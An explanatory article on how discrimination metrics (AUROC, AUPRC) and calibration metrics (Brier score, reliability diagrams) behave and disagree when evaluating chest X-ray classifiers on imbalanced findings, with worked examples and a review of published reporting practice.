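# Evaluating chest X-ray classifiers under class imbalance: why discrimination and calibration metrics can disagree

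## What the classifier produces and how it is scored

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that takes a chest radiograph and estimates how likely it is to show each abnormality, or finding, on a fixed list. Findings include pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), pleural effusion (fluid in the same space) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) reports that chest radiography is the most common imaging examination in the world, with over two billion procedures a year. Many findings appear on only a small share of those images, which makes classifiers harder to evaluate. A model can rank patients with a rare finding above the rest and still give badly wrong probabilities. Researchers therefore use several measures, and rarity affects them differently.

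### From one image to a list of scores

CheXNeXt, built by Rajpurkar and colleagues, is a typical classifier. It first shrinks the radiograph to 512 by 512 pixels. A convolutional neural network, a layered function with about seven million adjustable numbers, then combines small local patterns into features of the whole image. The last layer outputs 14 numbers, one per finding, and a sigmoid function maps each to a value between 0 and 1. CheXNeXt runs ten such networks and averages their outputs.

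The sigmoid acts on each number separately, so the 14 scores need not add up to one. A radiograph can score 0.9 for effusion and 0.8 for edema (fluid in the lung tissue), as it should if the patient has both. In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) label each image with a row of zeros and ones, one per finding. A row of all zeros means that the image shows none of the listed findings. The model is in effect 14 yes-or-no classifiers that share one network, and researchers usually score each finding separately.

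Converting a score into a yes or no requires a decision threshold, the value at which the program flags a radiograph. Rajpurkar and colleagues set a separate threshold for each finding, choosing the value that gave the best F1 score on images reserved for tuning. The F1 score balances catching cases against avoiding false alarms.

### ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert

Two public datasets recur throughout this literature. ChestX-ray14, which Wang and colleagues released as an extension of their earlier ChestX-ray8, holds 112,120 frontal radiographs of 30,805 patients from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health. For CheXpert, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) collected 224,316 radiographs of 65,240 patients from examinations at Stanford Hospital between 2002 and 2017. Both datasets are several years old, but Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography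 Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, count them among the large public collections that much current research still relies on.

Software extracted the labels for these images from the reports radiologists had written during routine care. The CheXpert program searches each report's summary section for mentions of each finding, then uses hand-written rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. It merges the mentions into one label per finding, which is positive if any mention is positive. This method scales to hundreds of thousands of images, but some of the labels are wrong.

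The share of positive labels varies a great deal, both between findings and between the two hospitals:

| Finding | ChestX-ray14 (share of images) | CheXpert (share of training studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Hernia | 0.2% | no label |
| Pneumonia | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Edema | 2.1% | 26.1% |
| Cardiomegaly | 2.5% | 12.3% |
| Consolidation | 4.2% | 6.8% |
| Pneumothorax | 4.7% | 9.2% |
| Atelectasis | 10.3% | 15.6% |
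| Pleural effusion | 11.9% | 40.3% |
| Infiltration | 17.7% | no label |
| Lung opacity | no label | 49.4% |

A study here is one examination, which may include more than one image. Across all of ChestX-ray14, 227 images are positive for hernia and 19,871 for infiltration, while 60,412 show none of the 14 findings. Edema is more than twelve times as common in CheXpert as in ChestX-ray14. The difference is presumably due partly to sicker patients in CheXpert and partly to different labelling software, but the counts alone don't show how much each contributes.

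Even within one dataset, the share of positives depends on how uncertain labels are treated. In CheXpert's training set, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) is labeled positive in 6.8% of studies and uncertain in 12.8%. Counting the uncertain studies as positive therefore gives nearly three times as many positives as counting them as negative.

### Prevalence in training, in testing and in the clinic

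Prevalence is the share of radiographs in a stated population that truly show a finding. Class imbalance is a large difference between the numbers of positive and negative examples in a dataset. For the same model, prevalence can differ between the training data, the test data and the clinic, so it matters which of these people mean when they call chest X-ray data "imbalanced", and they often don't specify.

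Imbalance in the training data affects what the network learns. Wang and colleagues found that their model had difficulty learning positive examples because the labels contained far more zeros than ones, so they gave errors on positives more weight. In a batch with 5 positive and 95 negative labels, their formula gives each positive a weight of 100/5 = 20 and each negative a weight of 100/95, or about 1.05. The two classes then carry equal total weight, even though the images are unchanged. A dataset's raw counts may therefore be a poor guide to the effective class balance during training.

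Class imbalance in the test set depends on how researchers choose the images. Rajpurkar and colleagues assembled a test set of 420 images with at least 50 positive labels for each finding, so every finding appears in roughly 12% of the images or more. That includes hernia, which appears in only 0.2% of the full dataset. Irvin and colleagues drew their 500 test studies at random, so each finding appears about as often as it does at the hospital. Excluding images can also shift the balance. Mosquera, Ferrer and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers*, kept one frontal image per patient and dropped every CheXpert image with a support device such as a tube or a pacemaker.

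Prevalence in the clinic depends on which patients come in, and developers cannot choose it. Irvin and colleagues mention a large set of radiographs from a lung cancer screening trial in which pneumothorax, consolidation and effusion are all uncommon. By contrast, Rafferty and Rajan point out that MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital, over-represents critically ill patients, so its labels are quite unlike those of a general hospital. A screening programme and an intensive care unit could run the same software and face very different prevalences, neither of which need match that of the training or test set.

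### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose that a classifier with a fixed threshold processes 1,000 radiographs, of which 50 show a pneumothorax. (The numbers are invented for the arithmetic.)

| | Pneumothorax present | Pneumothorax absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 true positives | 95 false positives | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives | 855 true negatives | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

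This table is a confusion matrix, and the common threshold-based measures are ratios of its cells:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of radiographs with the finding that the classifier flags: 40/50 = 80%.
- Specificity is the share of radiographs without the finding that it leaves unflagged: 855/950 = 90%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of flagged radiographs that truly show the finding: 40/135, or about 30%.

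Sensitivity and specificity each use one column of the table, while PPV uses a row that spans both columns. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe the difference in terms of what a doctor knows. Sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the patient's true state, which the doctor doesn't know when the prediction arrives, whereas PPV is conditional on the flag, which the doctor can see.

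Because PPV mixes the columns, it depends on how large they are. Of all radiographs, a fraction equal to sensitivity × prevalence are true alarms, and a fraction equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) are false ones. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives Bayes' rule for this case:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the numbers above, this is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), again about 30%. The same rule is simpler in odds, because a flag multiplies the odds of the finding by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.8/0.1 = 8. The odds were 50 to 950, or 1 to 19, before the flag and are 8 to 19 after it.

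For example, CheXNeXt detected lung masses with a sensitivity of 0.754 and a specificity of 0.911 at its chosen threshold. If both figures held in every population, PPV would be 68% where 20% of radiographs show a mass, 31% where 5.1% do (the share of mass labels in ChestX-ray14), and 4% where 0.5% do.

### Scoring the ranking

Sensitivity, specificity and PPV all describe performance at a single threshold. Other metrics use the order of the scores across every threshold to measure discrimination, which is how well the scores rank radiographs with the finding above those without it.

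In a small example, a classifier scores ten radiographs. Two show a pneumothorax and receive scores of 0.70 and 0.30. Of the eight that don't, four receive 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, and the other four each receive 0.05.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity, the share of negatives that the classifier wrongly flags, as the threshold falls. At a threshold of 0.70, the classifier flags one of the two positives and none of the eight negatives. At 0.40, it also flags one negative. At 0.30, it flags both positives and still only one negative. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is 0.94.

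AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. The example has 2 × 8 = 16 such pairs, and the positive scores higher in all but one, where the positive scores 0.30 and the negative 0.40. The AUROC is therefore 15/16, the same 0.94 as before. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and a random ranking 0.5, whatever the prevalence.

The precision-recall curve plots PPV against sensitivity over the same thresholds. In the example, PPV is 1 when the classifier finds the first case, falls to 1/2 with the false alarm, and rises to 2/3 when it finds the second case. The area under this curve is the AUPRC. Van Calster and colleagues remark that calculating it is not straightforward, and even with ten radiographs the result depends on the method. Averaging the PPV at the points where a new case appears, a common shortcut known as average precision,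 gives 0.83. Joining the points with straight lines and measuring the area beneath them gives 0.79.

Kocak, Klontzas and colleagues explain in *Evaluation metrics in medical imaging AI* that a random ranking has an AUPRC of about the prevalence, since flagging at random yields true cases in proportion to how common they are. The chance level is therefore 0.2 for the ten radiographs and 0.002 for hernia in ChestX-ray14. On CheXpert's test set, Irvin and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.97 and a similar AUPRC of 0.91 for pleural effusion, but an AUROC of at least 0.9 and a much lower AUPRC of 0.44 for consolidation.

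### Scoring the probabilities

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies in a given population. If a well-calibrated classifier assigns a probability of 70% to each radiograph in a large group, about 70% of them should show the finding.

A calibration plot, or reliability diagram, checks this across the whole range of probabilities. The analyst sorts the test radiographs by stated probability and divides them into groups of equal size, typically five or ten. For each group, the plot shows the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share of positives on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the stated probabilities are too high, and points above it mean they are too low. Because the plot changes with the choice of groups, some analysts fit a smooth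 curve instead.

Van Calster and colleagues draw such a plot for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, using data from 894 women. The curve lies almost entirely above the diagonal. The sum of a model's probabilities is the number of cases it predicts, and 23% more women in this group had a malignant tumour than ADNEX predicted. For the ten radiographs, the probabilities add up to 2, the true number of cases. A correct total is a weaker property than calibration, because probabilities that are too high for some patients and too low for others can still add up to the right number.

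The Brier score condenses the probabilities into one number, the mean squared difference between each stated probability and what turned out to be true:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of radiographs, pᵢ is the probability the classifier assigns to radiograph i, and yᵢ is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. Mosquera and colleagues compute one Brier score per finding. A lower score is better, and a score of zero requires a probability of 1 for every positive and 0 for every negative. In the example, the largest contribution comes from a positive radiograph assigned a probability of 0.30, which adds (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. The ten terms sum to 0.81, so the Brier score is 0.081.

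The Brier score is a proper measure, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. It depends on both discrimination and calibration, so a poor score can result from weakness in either. What counts as a good score also depends on prevalence. A model that assigns every radiograph the same probability, the prevalence π, has a Brier score of π × (1 − π). This is 0.16 for the ten radiographs, 0.25 for a finding present in half of all images, and about 0.002 for hernia in ChestX-ray14.

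## Why good ranking can go with wrong probabilities

AUROC depends only on the order of a classifier's scores, while calibration depends on their values. A classifier can therefore rank radiographs well even when its probabilities are badly wrong. It can also output calibrated probabilities for a set of radiographs without ranking them any better than chance.

### Changing the scores but not their order

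Replacing each score in the ten-radiograph example with its square root keeps the radiographs in the same order, so the AUROC is still 15/16. The two positives move from 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.84 and 0.55, and the highest negative moves from 0.40 to 0.63. The probabilities now add up to 4.0, twice the true number of cases, and the Brier score rises from 0.081 to 0.123. Dividing every original score by 100 would also leave the AUROC unchanged, but the classifier would then predict one pneumothorax in 500 radiographs when the true figure is one in five.

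*proxymate* (2026), a paper on correcting proxy estimates, includes a short proof that applying a strictly increasing function h to the scores never changes AUROC. Let S₁ be the score of a random positive and S₀ the score of a random negative, so that AUROC is the probability that S₁ > S₀. Because h is strictly increasing, h(S₁) > h(S₀) exactly when S₁ > S₀, so the probability stays the same. The same is true of other ranking measures. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that AUPRC also ignores the size of the scores.

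The word "strictly" matters because a function that merges different scores creates ties. If the positive at 0.30 and the negative at 0.40 both received 0.35, that pair would count as half a success under the usual convention, and the AUROC would rise from 0.94 to 0.97.

A model can rank perfectly and still give badly wrong probabilities. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a model that scores every negative just below 0.5 and every positive just above it. Its AUROC is 1, but its probabilities are off by about 0.5 for everybody. The error can be even larger. A model that gave negatives 0.98 and positives 0.99 would also rank perfectly, and for a rare finding its probabilities would be off by almost 1 for almost everybody, so the paper is not quite right to call its own example "maximally miscalibrated".

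For this reason, *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) describes AUROC as a measure of potential predictive ability. A high AUROC means that some relabelling of the scores would give useful probabilities, but the current probabilities may still be wrong. Wrong probabilities are easier to repair than a poor order because developers can relabel the scores without changing the network. No strictly increasing relabelling can improve a poor order, so *proxymate* recommends retraining, new inputs or a different model in that case.

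### Correct probabilities that rank nothing

The opposite case is a model that ignores the image and predicts a probability equal to the prevalence for every radiograph. If 0.2% of radiographs show a hernia and the model always predicts 0.2%, it is perfectly calibrated because its only predicted probability matches the observed frequency.

A model that predicts the prevalence for every image is calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every positive ties with every negative. Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, a paper on medical imaging, use this model to show that calibration is not enough for useful predictions. Flores and colleagues call it the "climatological forecast", a term from weather forecasting, because it is like predicting the same chance of rain every day. Such a forecast would not help a radiologist decide which patient to look at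 first.

### How prevalence changes a correct probability

Good ranking with wrong probabilities also occurs in practice, when a hospital uses a good model at a different prevalence from that in the model's training data.

Suppose a classifier gives correct probabilities in a population where a share π of radiographs show the finding, and the share in a new population is π′. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker show how to correct the probabilities for the new population in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. They assume that only the proportions of the classes change, so radiographs with a pneumothorax look the same in both populations, and so do radiographs without one. This is called prevalence shift or label shift.

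Under that assumption, an image carries the same evidence in both places, and Bayes' rule needs only a new starting point. If p is the old probability for an image, the new one is

p′ = p(π′/π) / [p(π′/π) + (1 − p)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)]

The formula is easier to read in odds. Dividing p′ by 1 − p′ removes the denominator:

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

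log odds(p′) = log odds(p) + log odds(π′) − log odds(π)

Every radiograph's log odds therefore shift by the same amount, the difference between the log odds of the new and the old prevalence. Going from 50% prevalence to 1% divides all the odds by 99, which subtracts 4.60 from the natural log odds. A probability of 50% drops to 1%, 90% drops to 8.3%, and 99% drops to 50%.

Shifting them all by the same amount doesn't change the order of the scores, so AUROC is the same with or without the correction. A developer who looks only at AUROC can't tell when the correction is missing.

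Prevalence can differ greatly between real collections of chest X-rays. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten published models on 12 datasets from six countries. Pneumothorax appeared in under 1% of images in three of the datasets and in 19% of images in a dataset from a hospital in Nagoya, Japan. Pleural effusion ranged from 2.9% in a Spanish dataset to 57% in a German one. If the images with effusion were alike in these two datasets, and so were the images without it, the odds of effusion for the same image would be about 44 times higher in the German dataset. An image with a correct probability of 10% in the Spanish dataset would have a correct probability of 83% in the German one.

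Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data, where the assumption holds by design. They trained a small neural network on equal numbers from two classes and applied it to test sets with varying proportions. When one class made up 10% of the test set, the uncorrected network classified 90.1% of cases correctly, and correcting for the true proportion raised this to 94.0%. When the test set was balanced like the training set, the correction changed nothing, as expected.

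One can also move the decision threshold and leave the probabilities unchanged. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained on balanced classes and used where positives are four times as common as negatives, for which the threshold should drop from 0.5 to 0.2. By the same reasoning, it should rise to 0.99 at 1% prevalence.

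AUROC is independent of prevalence only under the same kind of assumption, that the distribution of scores within each class stays fixed. AUROC compares one random positive with one random negative, so it depends on which cases are in each class but not on how many there are. Flores and colleagues argue that fixed distributions are plausible in many clinical settings, because the disease produces the image features and only its prevalence varies between populations. But if a clinic with fewer pneumothoraces also sees smaller ones, the positives will score lower there and AUROC will fall.

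### A classifier with an AUROC of 0.90

An invented classifier with simple score distributions puts numbers on all this. Suppose that its scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for radiographs without the finding, and a normal distribution with mean d and the same standard deviation for radiographs with it. The difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's score is then also normal, with mean d and standard deviation √2. It follows that

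AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An AUROC of 0.90 requires d = 1.81.

To catch 80% of positives, the threshold has to lie 0.84 below their mean, at a score of 0.97. Of the negatives, 16.6% score higher than that. Both percentages describe a single class, so they are the same at any prevalence, and so is the AUROC of 0.90. The number of false alarms for each true one is not:

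| Prevalence | True alarms per 10,000 radiographs | False alarms per 10,000 | PPV | True risk at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 829 | 83% | 53% |
| 10% | 800 | 1,492 | 35% | 11% |
| 1% | 80 | 1,642 | 4.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.2% | 16 | 1,655 | about 1% | 0.2% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. PPV is the average risk among all flagged radiographs, while the last column is the risk of a radiograph scoring right at the threshold. Most flagged radiographs score above the threshold, so PPV is larger.

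When the scores are normal with equal spread, the correct log odds are a straight-line function of the score s:

log odds = d × s − d²/2 + log odds(prevalence)

Silva Filho and colleagues note that the logistic curve, a standard tool for recalibration, follows from exactly this assumption about the scores.

Suppose that the developers trained the classifier on equal numbers of positives and negatives, a common way to give a rare class more weight in training, and that it learned the correct probabilities for that mixture. For a radiograph at the threshold, the log odds are 1.81 × 0.97 − 1.64 + 0, or about 0.12, which is a probability of 53%. If a hospital then uses the classifier where the prevalence is 1%, it still outputs 53% for that radiograph, but the correct log odds are 0.12 − 4.60 = −4.48, so the true risk is 1.1%.

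The classifier overstates the probability for the other radiographs too. At 1% prevalence, its average stated probability is about 26%, so it predicts about 2,600 cases in 10,000 radiographs when there are only 100. Subtracting 4.60 from every radiograph's log odds lowers the predicted number to 100 but leaves the AUROC at 0.90. Anyone who acts on the stated probabilities will make very different decisions before and after this correction.

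Correct probabilities can look disappointingly low when prevalence is low. After the correction, only about 5% of the true cases have a predicted probability above 50%. This doesn't mean the model is faulty, because the starting odds are 1 to 99 and a classifier with an AUROC of 0.90 doesn't provide enough evidence to raise the probability above 50% for most patients.

The example is not unusually pessimistic. With a threshold low enough to catch 95% of positives, its classifier would have a specificity of 57%. At that sensitivity, the best models that Xu and colleagues tested averaged only 37% specificity and 19% PPV.

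### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

It is possible to separate the contributions of ranking and calibration to the Brier score. Start by grouping the radiographs by stated probability. Group k contains nₖ of the N radiographs, all with stated probability pₖ, and a share fₖ of them show the finding. The mean squared error in the group is

fₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − fₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ)

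The first term on the right is the squared gap between what the classifier states and what happens. The second is the error that would remain if the classifier stated fₖ, the right number for that group. Averaged over all groups, the second term equals π(1 − π) minus the variance of the group frequencies around the prevalence π. The whole score is therefore

Brier score = Σ(nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ(nₖ/N)(fₖ − π)² + π(1 − π)

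The three terms are:

- Calibration error, which is zero when every group's stated probability matches its observed frequency.
- Resolution, which is large when the groups differ a lot in how often they contain the finding. It is subtracted, so it improves the score.
- Outcome uncertainty, which depends on the prevalence and on nothing else.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this decomposition in 1973. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that each term can be computed from the Brier scores of the original probabilities, the recalibrated probabilities, and a constant forecast at the prevalence. The calibration error is the amount by which recalibration lowers the score. The resolution is the constant forecast's score minus the recalibrated score, and the outcome uncertainty is the constant forecast's score.

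In practice, most radiographs have a stated probability that no other radiograph shares. Each group then has one member and a frequency of 0 or 1, so the formula is no longer useful. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by merging neighbouring scores until the observed frequency never falls as the score rises. In the ten-radiograph example, the seven lowest scores all belong to negatives and receive a recalibrated probability of 0. The positive at 0.30 and the negative at 0.40 are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both a probability of 0.5. The positive at 0.70 receives 1. The recalibrated Brier score is 0.05. The original score of 0.081 therefore equals a calibration error of 0.031, minus a resolution of 0.11, plus an outcome uncertainty of 0.16. Ten radiographs are far too few for reliable estimates,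 but the same calculation applies to larger datasets.

Dimitriadis and colleagues apply the method to real solar flare forecasts, where ranking and calibration disagree. A forecast from the Korean space weather agency was well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.007, but its resolution was only 0.035. One from Trinity College Dublin had a better resolution, 0.052, but a much larger calibration error, 0.034. The Korean forecast had the better Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193, although it was worse at telling days with flares from days without them. If both forecasts were recalibrated, the Dublin one would have the better Brier score.

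Order-preserving changes leave resolution, as they calculate it, untouched, just as they do AUROC. All the damage from a missed prevalence correction therefore lands in the calibration error. The classifier with an AUROC of 0.90 shows this clearly:

| Prevalence | Outcome uncertainty | Resolution | Brier score with correct probabilities | Calibration error if trained on equal classes and not corrected |
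|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.122 | 0.128 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.031 | 0.059 | 0.069 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0011 | 0.0088 | 0.119 |
| 0.2% | 0.0020 | 0.0001 | 0.0019 | 0.126 |

The uncorrected classifier's Brier score is the sum of the last two columns. It is 0.128 in every row because the classifier's errors on positives mirror its errors on negatives. At 1% prevalence, that is about thirteen times the 0.0099 that a constant prediction of 1% would score. A hospital choosing between the two by Brier score would therefore pick the constant prediction, even though it ignores the image. If it used AUROC instead, it would pick the classifier, whose probabilities are useless without correction. Correcting the classifier with a single subtraction would give the hospital a better model than either.

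### Comparing findings of different prevalence

The fourth column of the table also shows why Brier scores for different findings are hard to compare. The classifier with correct probabilities scores 0.128 at 50% prevalence and 0.0019 at 0.2%, although its AUROC is the same and its calibration is perfect at both. Nearly all of the difference comes from outcome uncertainty, which no classifier can influence.

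At 0.2% prevalence, outcome uncertainty makes up almost the entire Brier score. The best score this classifier can achieve is 0.0019, and always predicting the prevalence gets 0.0020. In ChestX-ray14, a model that always predicted the prevalence would score about 0.10 for pleural effusion and 0.002 for hernia. This fiftyfold difference comes from prevalence and does not mean that the model is better at detecting hernias.

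Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, uses one patient to show that the Brier score can depend more on the patient's true risk than on the model's error. If the true risk is q and the model predicts p, the expected Brier score is p² − 2pq + q. A prediction that is off by 0.1 raises the expected score by 0.1² = 0.01, whatever the true risk. If the true risk rises from 10% to 20% and the model predicts it exactly both times, the expected score rises by 0.07.

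Hoessly confirms this with simulated patients whose true risks are known. A model that overestimated every patient's risk of osteoporosis by ten percentage points had a median Brier score of 0.064. A model that predicted every patient's risk of smoking exactly had a worse median score, 0.168, because smoking was more common. Hoessly advises comparing Brier scores directly only on the same data.

Even on the same data, squared error may judge errors in small probabilities differently from how a doctor would. In another of Hoessly's examples, an event has a true probability of 10%. One model predicts 0% and another 25%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.100 and 0.1125, so the model that rules the event out scores better. For a finding with a prevalence of 0.2%, predicting 0.4% for everybody doubles the estimated risk but adds only 0.000004 to the score. Mosquera and colleagues warn that when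 imbalance is large, the majority class dominates measures of this kind, and a good value can hide failures on the minority class.

A common remedy is to divide by the Brier score of a naive model. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists this version as the Brier skill score. In its usual form, it is one minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the Brier score from always predicting the prevalence. Always predicting the prevalence then scores 0 for every finding, so it no longer looks good on hernias just because they are rare. Skill scores still aren't comparable across findings with different prevalences. With correct probabilities, the classifier with an AUROC of 0.90 has a skill score of 0.49 at 50% prevalence, 0.35 at 10%, 0.11 at 1% and 0.04 at 0.2%.

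## The view that AUROC hides failure on rare findings

Researchers agree that AUROC ignores calibration. Some also argue that it gives a misleading picture of discrimination when a finding is rare. They recommend reporting PPV and the precision-recall curve, and using AUPRC alongside AUROC or in place of it.

### Low false positive rates and many false alarms

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue the point with simulated classifiers. They drew random scores for 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives, keeping each class's score distribution the same. For one classifier, a threshold that detected half of the positives also flagged 16% of the negatives. This gave 500 true positives in both datasets, but false positives rose from 160 in the balanced data to 1,600 in the imbalanced data, and PPV fell from 76% to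 24%. Both results correspond to the same point on the ROC curve, and the AUROC was 0.80 in each case.

The ROC plot is correct in both cases, but Saito and Rehmsmeier object to how people read it. A specificity of 84% generally means that most alarms are genuine when the classes are balanced, but not when negatives outnumber positives ten to one. Readers can easily assume that most alarms are genuine in both cases because 84% sounds high.

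They also simulated two classifiers that share an AUROC of 0.80 but make different mistakes. One has "good early retrieval": its highest scores go almost entirely to positives, though many other positives score low. The other has "poor early retrieval": it gives most positives high scores, but some negatives score just as high. Their score distributions imply these numbers of false alarms for 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives:

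| Share of positives caught | False alarms with good early retrieval | False alarms with poor early retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 543 |
| 50% | 625 | 1,591 |
| 90% | 6,561 | 4,377 |

The two classifiers have the same AUROC, but the one with better early retrieval has the higher AUPRC. A radiologist who wants a short list of likely cases should choose that one, while a screening programme that has to catch 90% of cases would be better off with the other. Choosing by AUPRC therefore prioritises the short list over screening, and *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes that imbalance alone justifies this.

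Mosquera and colleagues add that much of the ROC curve covers thresholds nobody would use. When the invented classifier with an AUROC of 0.90 catches 80% of positives, it also flags 16.6% of negatives. At 1% prevalence, that is about 20 false alarms for each true positive. If a hospital would accept no more than that, its usable thresholds all lie in the leftmost 17% of the plot, where the area under the curve is at most 0.166 × 0.80, or 0.13. The rest of the AUROC, at least 0.77, comes from thresholds the hospital would never choose.

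Mosquera and colleagues cite two other simulation studies that support the same conclusion. Ozenne, Subtil and Maucort-Boulch (2015) varied the class imbalance and found that AUPRC correlated with precision more closely than AUROC did. They concluded that AUPRC better reflects how well a biomarker discriminates in rare diseases. The correlation is not very surprising, since AUPRC is an average of precision. Sahiner and colleagues (2017) compared the two measures' statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference between two classifiers. AUPRC could have more power when positives were few, and AUROC had slightly more when the classes were balanced.

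The choice of measure can also change which model scores best on real data. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested five programs that search a worm's genome for microRNA genes, which code for small regulatory molecules. Only 111 (0.8%) of the 13,555 candidates were real. A program called RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of just 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a higher AUPRC, 0.106. It could find a quarter of the genes with a quarter of its predictions correct, and no other program came close to that. MiRFinder would be the better choice for a laboratory that has to check each prediction by experiment.

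### What papers reported in 2019 and 2020

To find out how much this matters in chest radiology, Mosquera and colleagues reviewed 68 articles published in 2019 and 2020, which they found through PubMed and the proceedings of MICCAI, a large conference on medical image computing. They excluded papers that did not state the class balance of their test set, as well as papers on COVID-19, because an earlier review had found many of the COVID-19 papers to be of poor quality.

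AUROC was the main measure in 57 of the 68 and accuracy in eight. The F1 score, the Brier score and recall were each the main measure in one. The reviewers called a test set imbalanced if the smaller class made up less than 33% of the images, which was true of 54 articles. Of these 54:

- 50 used AUROC or accuracy as the main measure.
- 30 reported none of the measures that the reviewers considered informative about the rarer class, such as PPV, AUPRC or the F1 score.
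- 9 reported or discussed calibration or model uncertainty in some way.

None of the 14 articles with balanced test sets considered calibration at all.

The review counts accuracy and AUROC together, although they have different problems. If 1% of radiographs show a finding, a model that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99%, but its AUROC is only 0.5 if it gives every image the same score. The count of 50 therefore combines accuracy, on which a useless model can score well, with AUROC, on which it can't. The more informative figure is the 30 articles that gave readers no way to see how many alarms were false.

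The pattern also appeared in genomics. Saito and Rehmsmeier looked at 33 papers with imbalanced data and found that 22 used ROC analysis and four used precision-recall curves.

These counts come from papers that are six or more years old, and practice may have changed. Advice has partly changed. *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence* (Sourlos, Vliegenthart and Santinha, 2024) lists AUROC, AUPRC and the F1 score for classification at low prevalence. Reporting these three metrics would give readers a better idea of the false alarms, but no information about calibration.

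### Edema and effusion in ChestX-ray14

Mosquera and colleagues then tested how the measures behave on real radiographs. They trained DenseNet-121, a widely used convolutional network, separately on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, using an ordinary loss function with no extra weight for positives. For each dataset, they set aside 20% of the images for testing and divided the rest into training and tuning sets. They repeated the procedure with five random splits and averaged the results.

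In ChestX-ray14, the network had an AUROC of 0.91 for edema and 0.89 for pleural effusion, so by that measure it detects the two about equally well. But the AUPRC was 0.05 for edema and 0.39 for effusion. This means that, averaged over all levels of sensitivity, about 95% of the network's edema flags would be false, compared with 61% of its effusion flags. The authors conclude that the system would be of little use for detecting edema, which could not be inferred from the AUROC.

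The same thing happened in CheXpert, where lung opacity and pneumonia had similar ROC curves but very different precision-recall curves. In both datasets, specificity was high for every finding, while PPV tended to fall as findings became rarer. Results for the rarest findings also varied more between the five splits, because they depended on few positive images.

### Separate Brier scores for positives and negatives

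The experiment also tested the Brier score, which has a similar weakness. Mosquera and colleagues adopt a remedy from Wallace and Dahabreh (2014), who compute the score separately within each class:

Brier⁺ = (1/N⁺) × Σ (1 − pᵢ)², summed over the N⁺ positives

Brier⁻ = (1/N⁻) × Σ pᵢ², summed over the N⁻ negatives

The Balanced Brier score is the sum of the two:

Balanced Brier = Brier⁺ + Brier⁻

The ordinary Brier score is also a combination of these two numbers, but it weights them by how common each class is:

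Brier = π × Brier⁺ + (1 − π) × Brier⁻

where π is the prevalence. For the ten radiographs in the earlier example, Brier⁺ is 0.29 and Brier⁻ is 0.029. The ordinary score is 0.2 × 0.29 + 0.8 × 0.029 = 0.081, as before, and the Balanced Brier score is 0.32.

On one positive and 99 negatives, a model that always predicts zero has an ordinary Brier score of 0.01, which looks excellent. But its Brier⁻ is 0 and its Brier⁺ is 1, the worst possible value, so its Balanced Brier score is 1.

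The trained network showed a milder form of the same pattern. By the ordinary Brier score, it seemed to perform about equally well on all findings. But for the rare findings, Brier⁺ was by far the larger part, meaning the network gave low probabilities to many images that showed the finding. Mosquera and colleagues call this a central result because the ordinary score would have hidden it.

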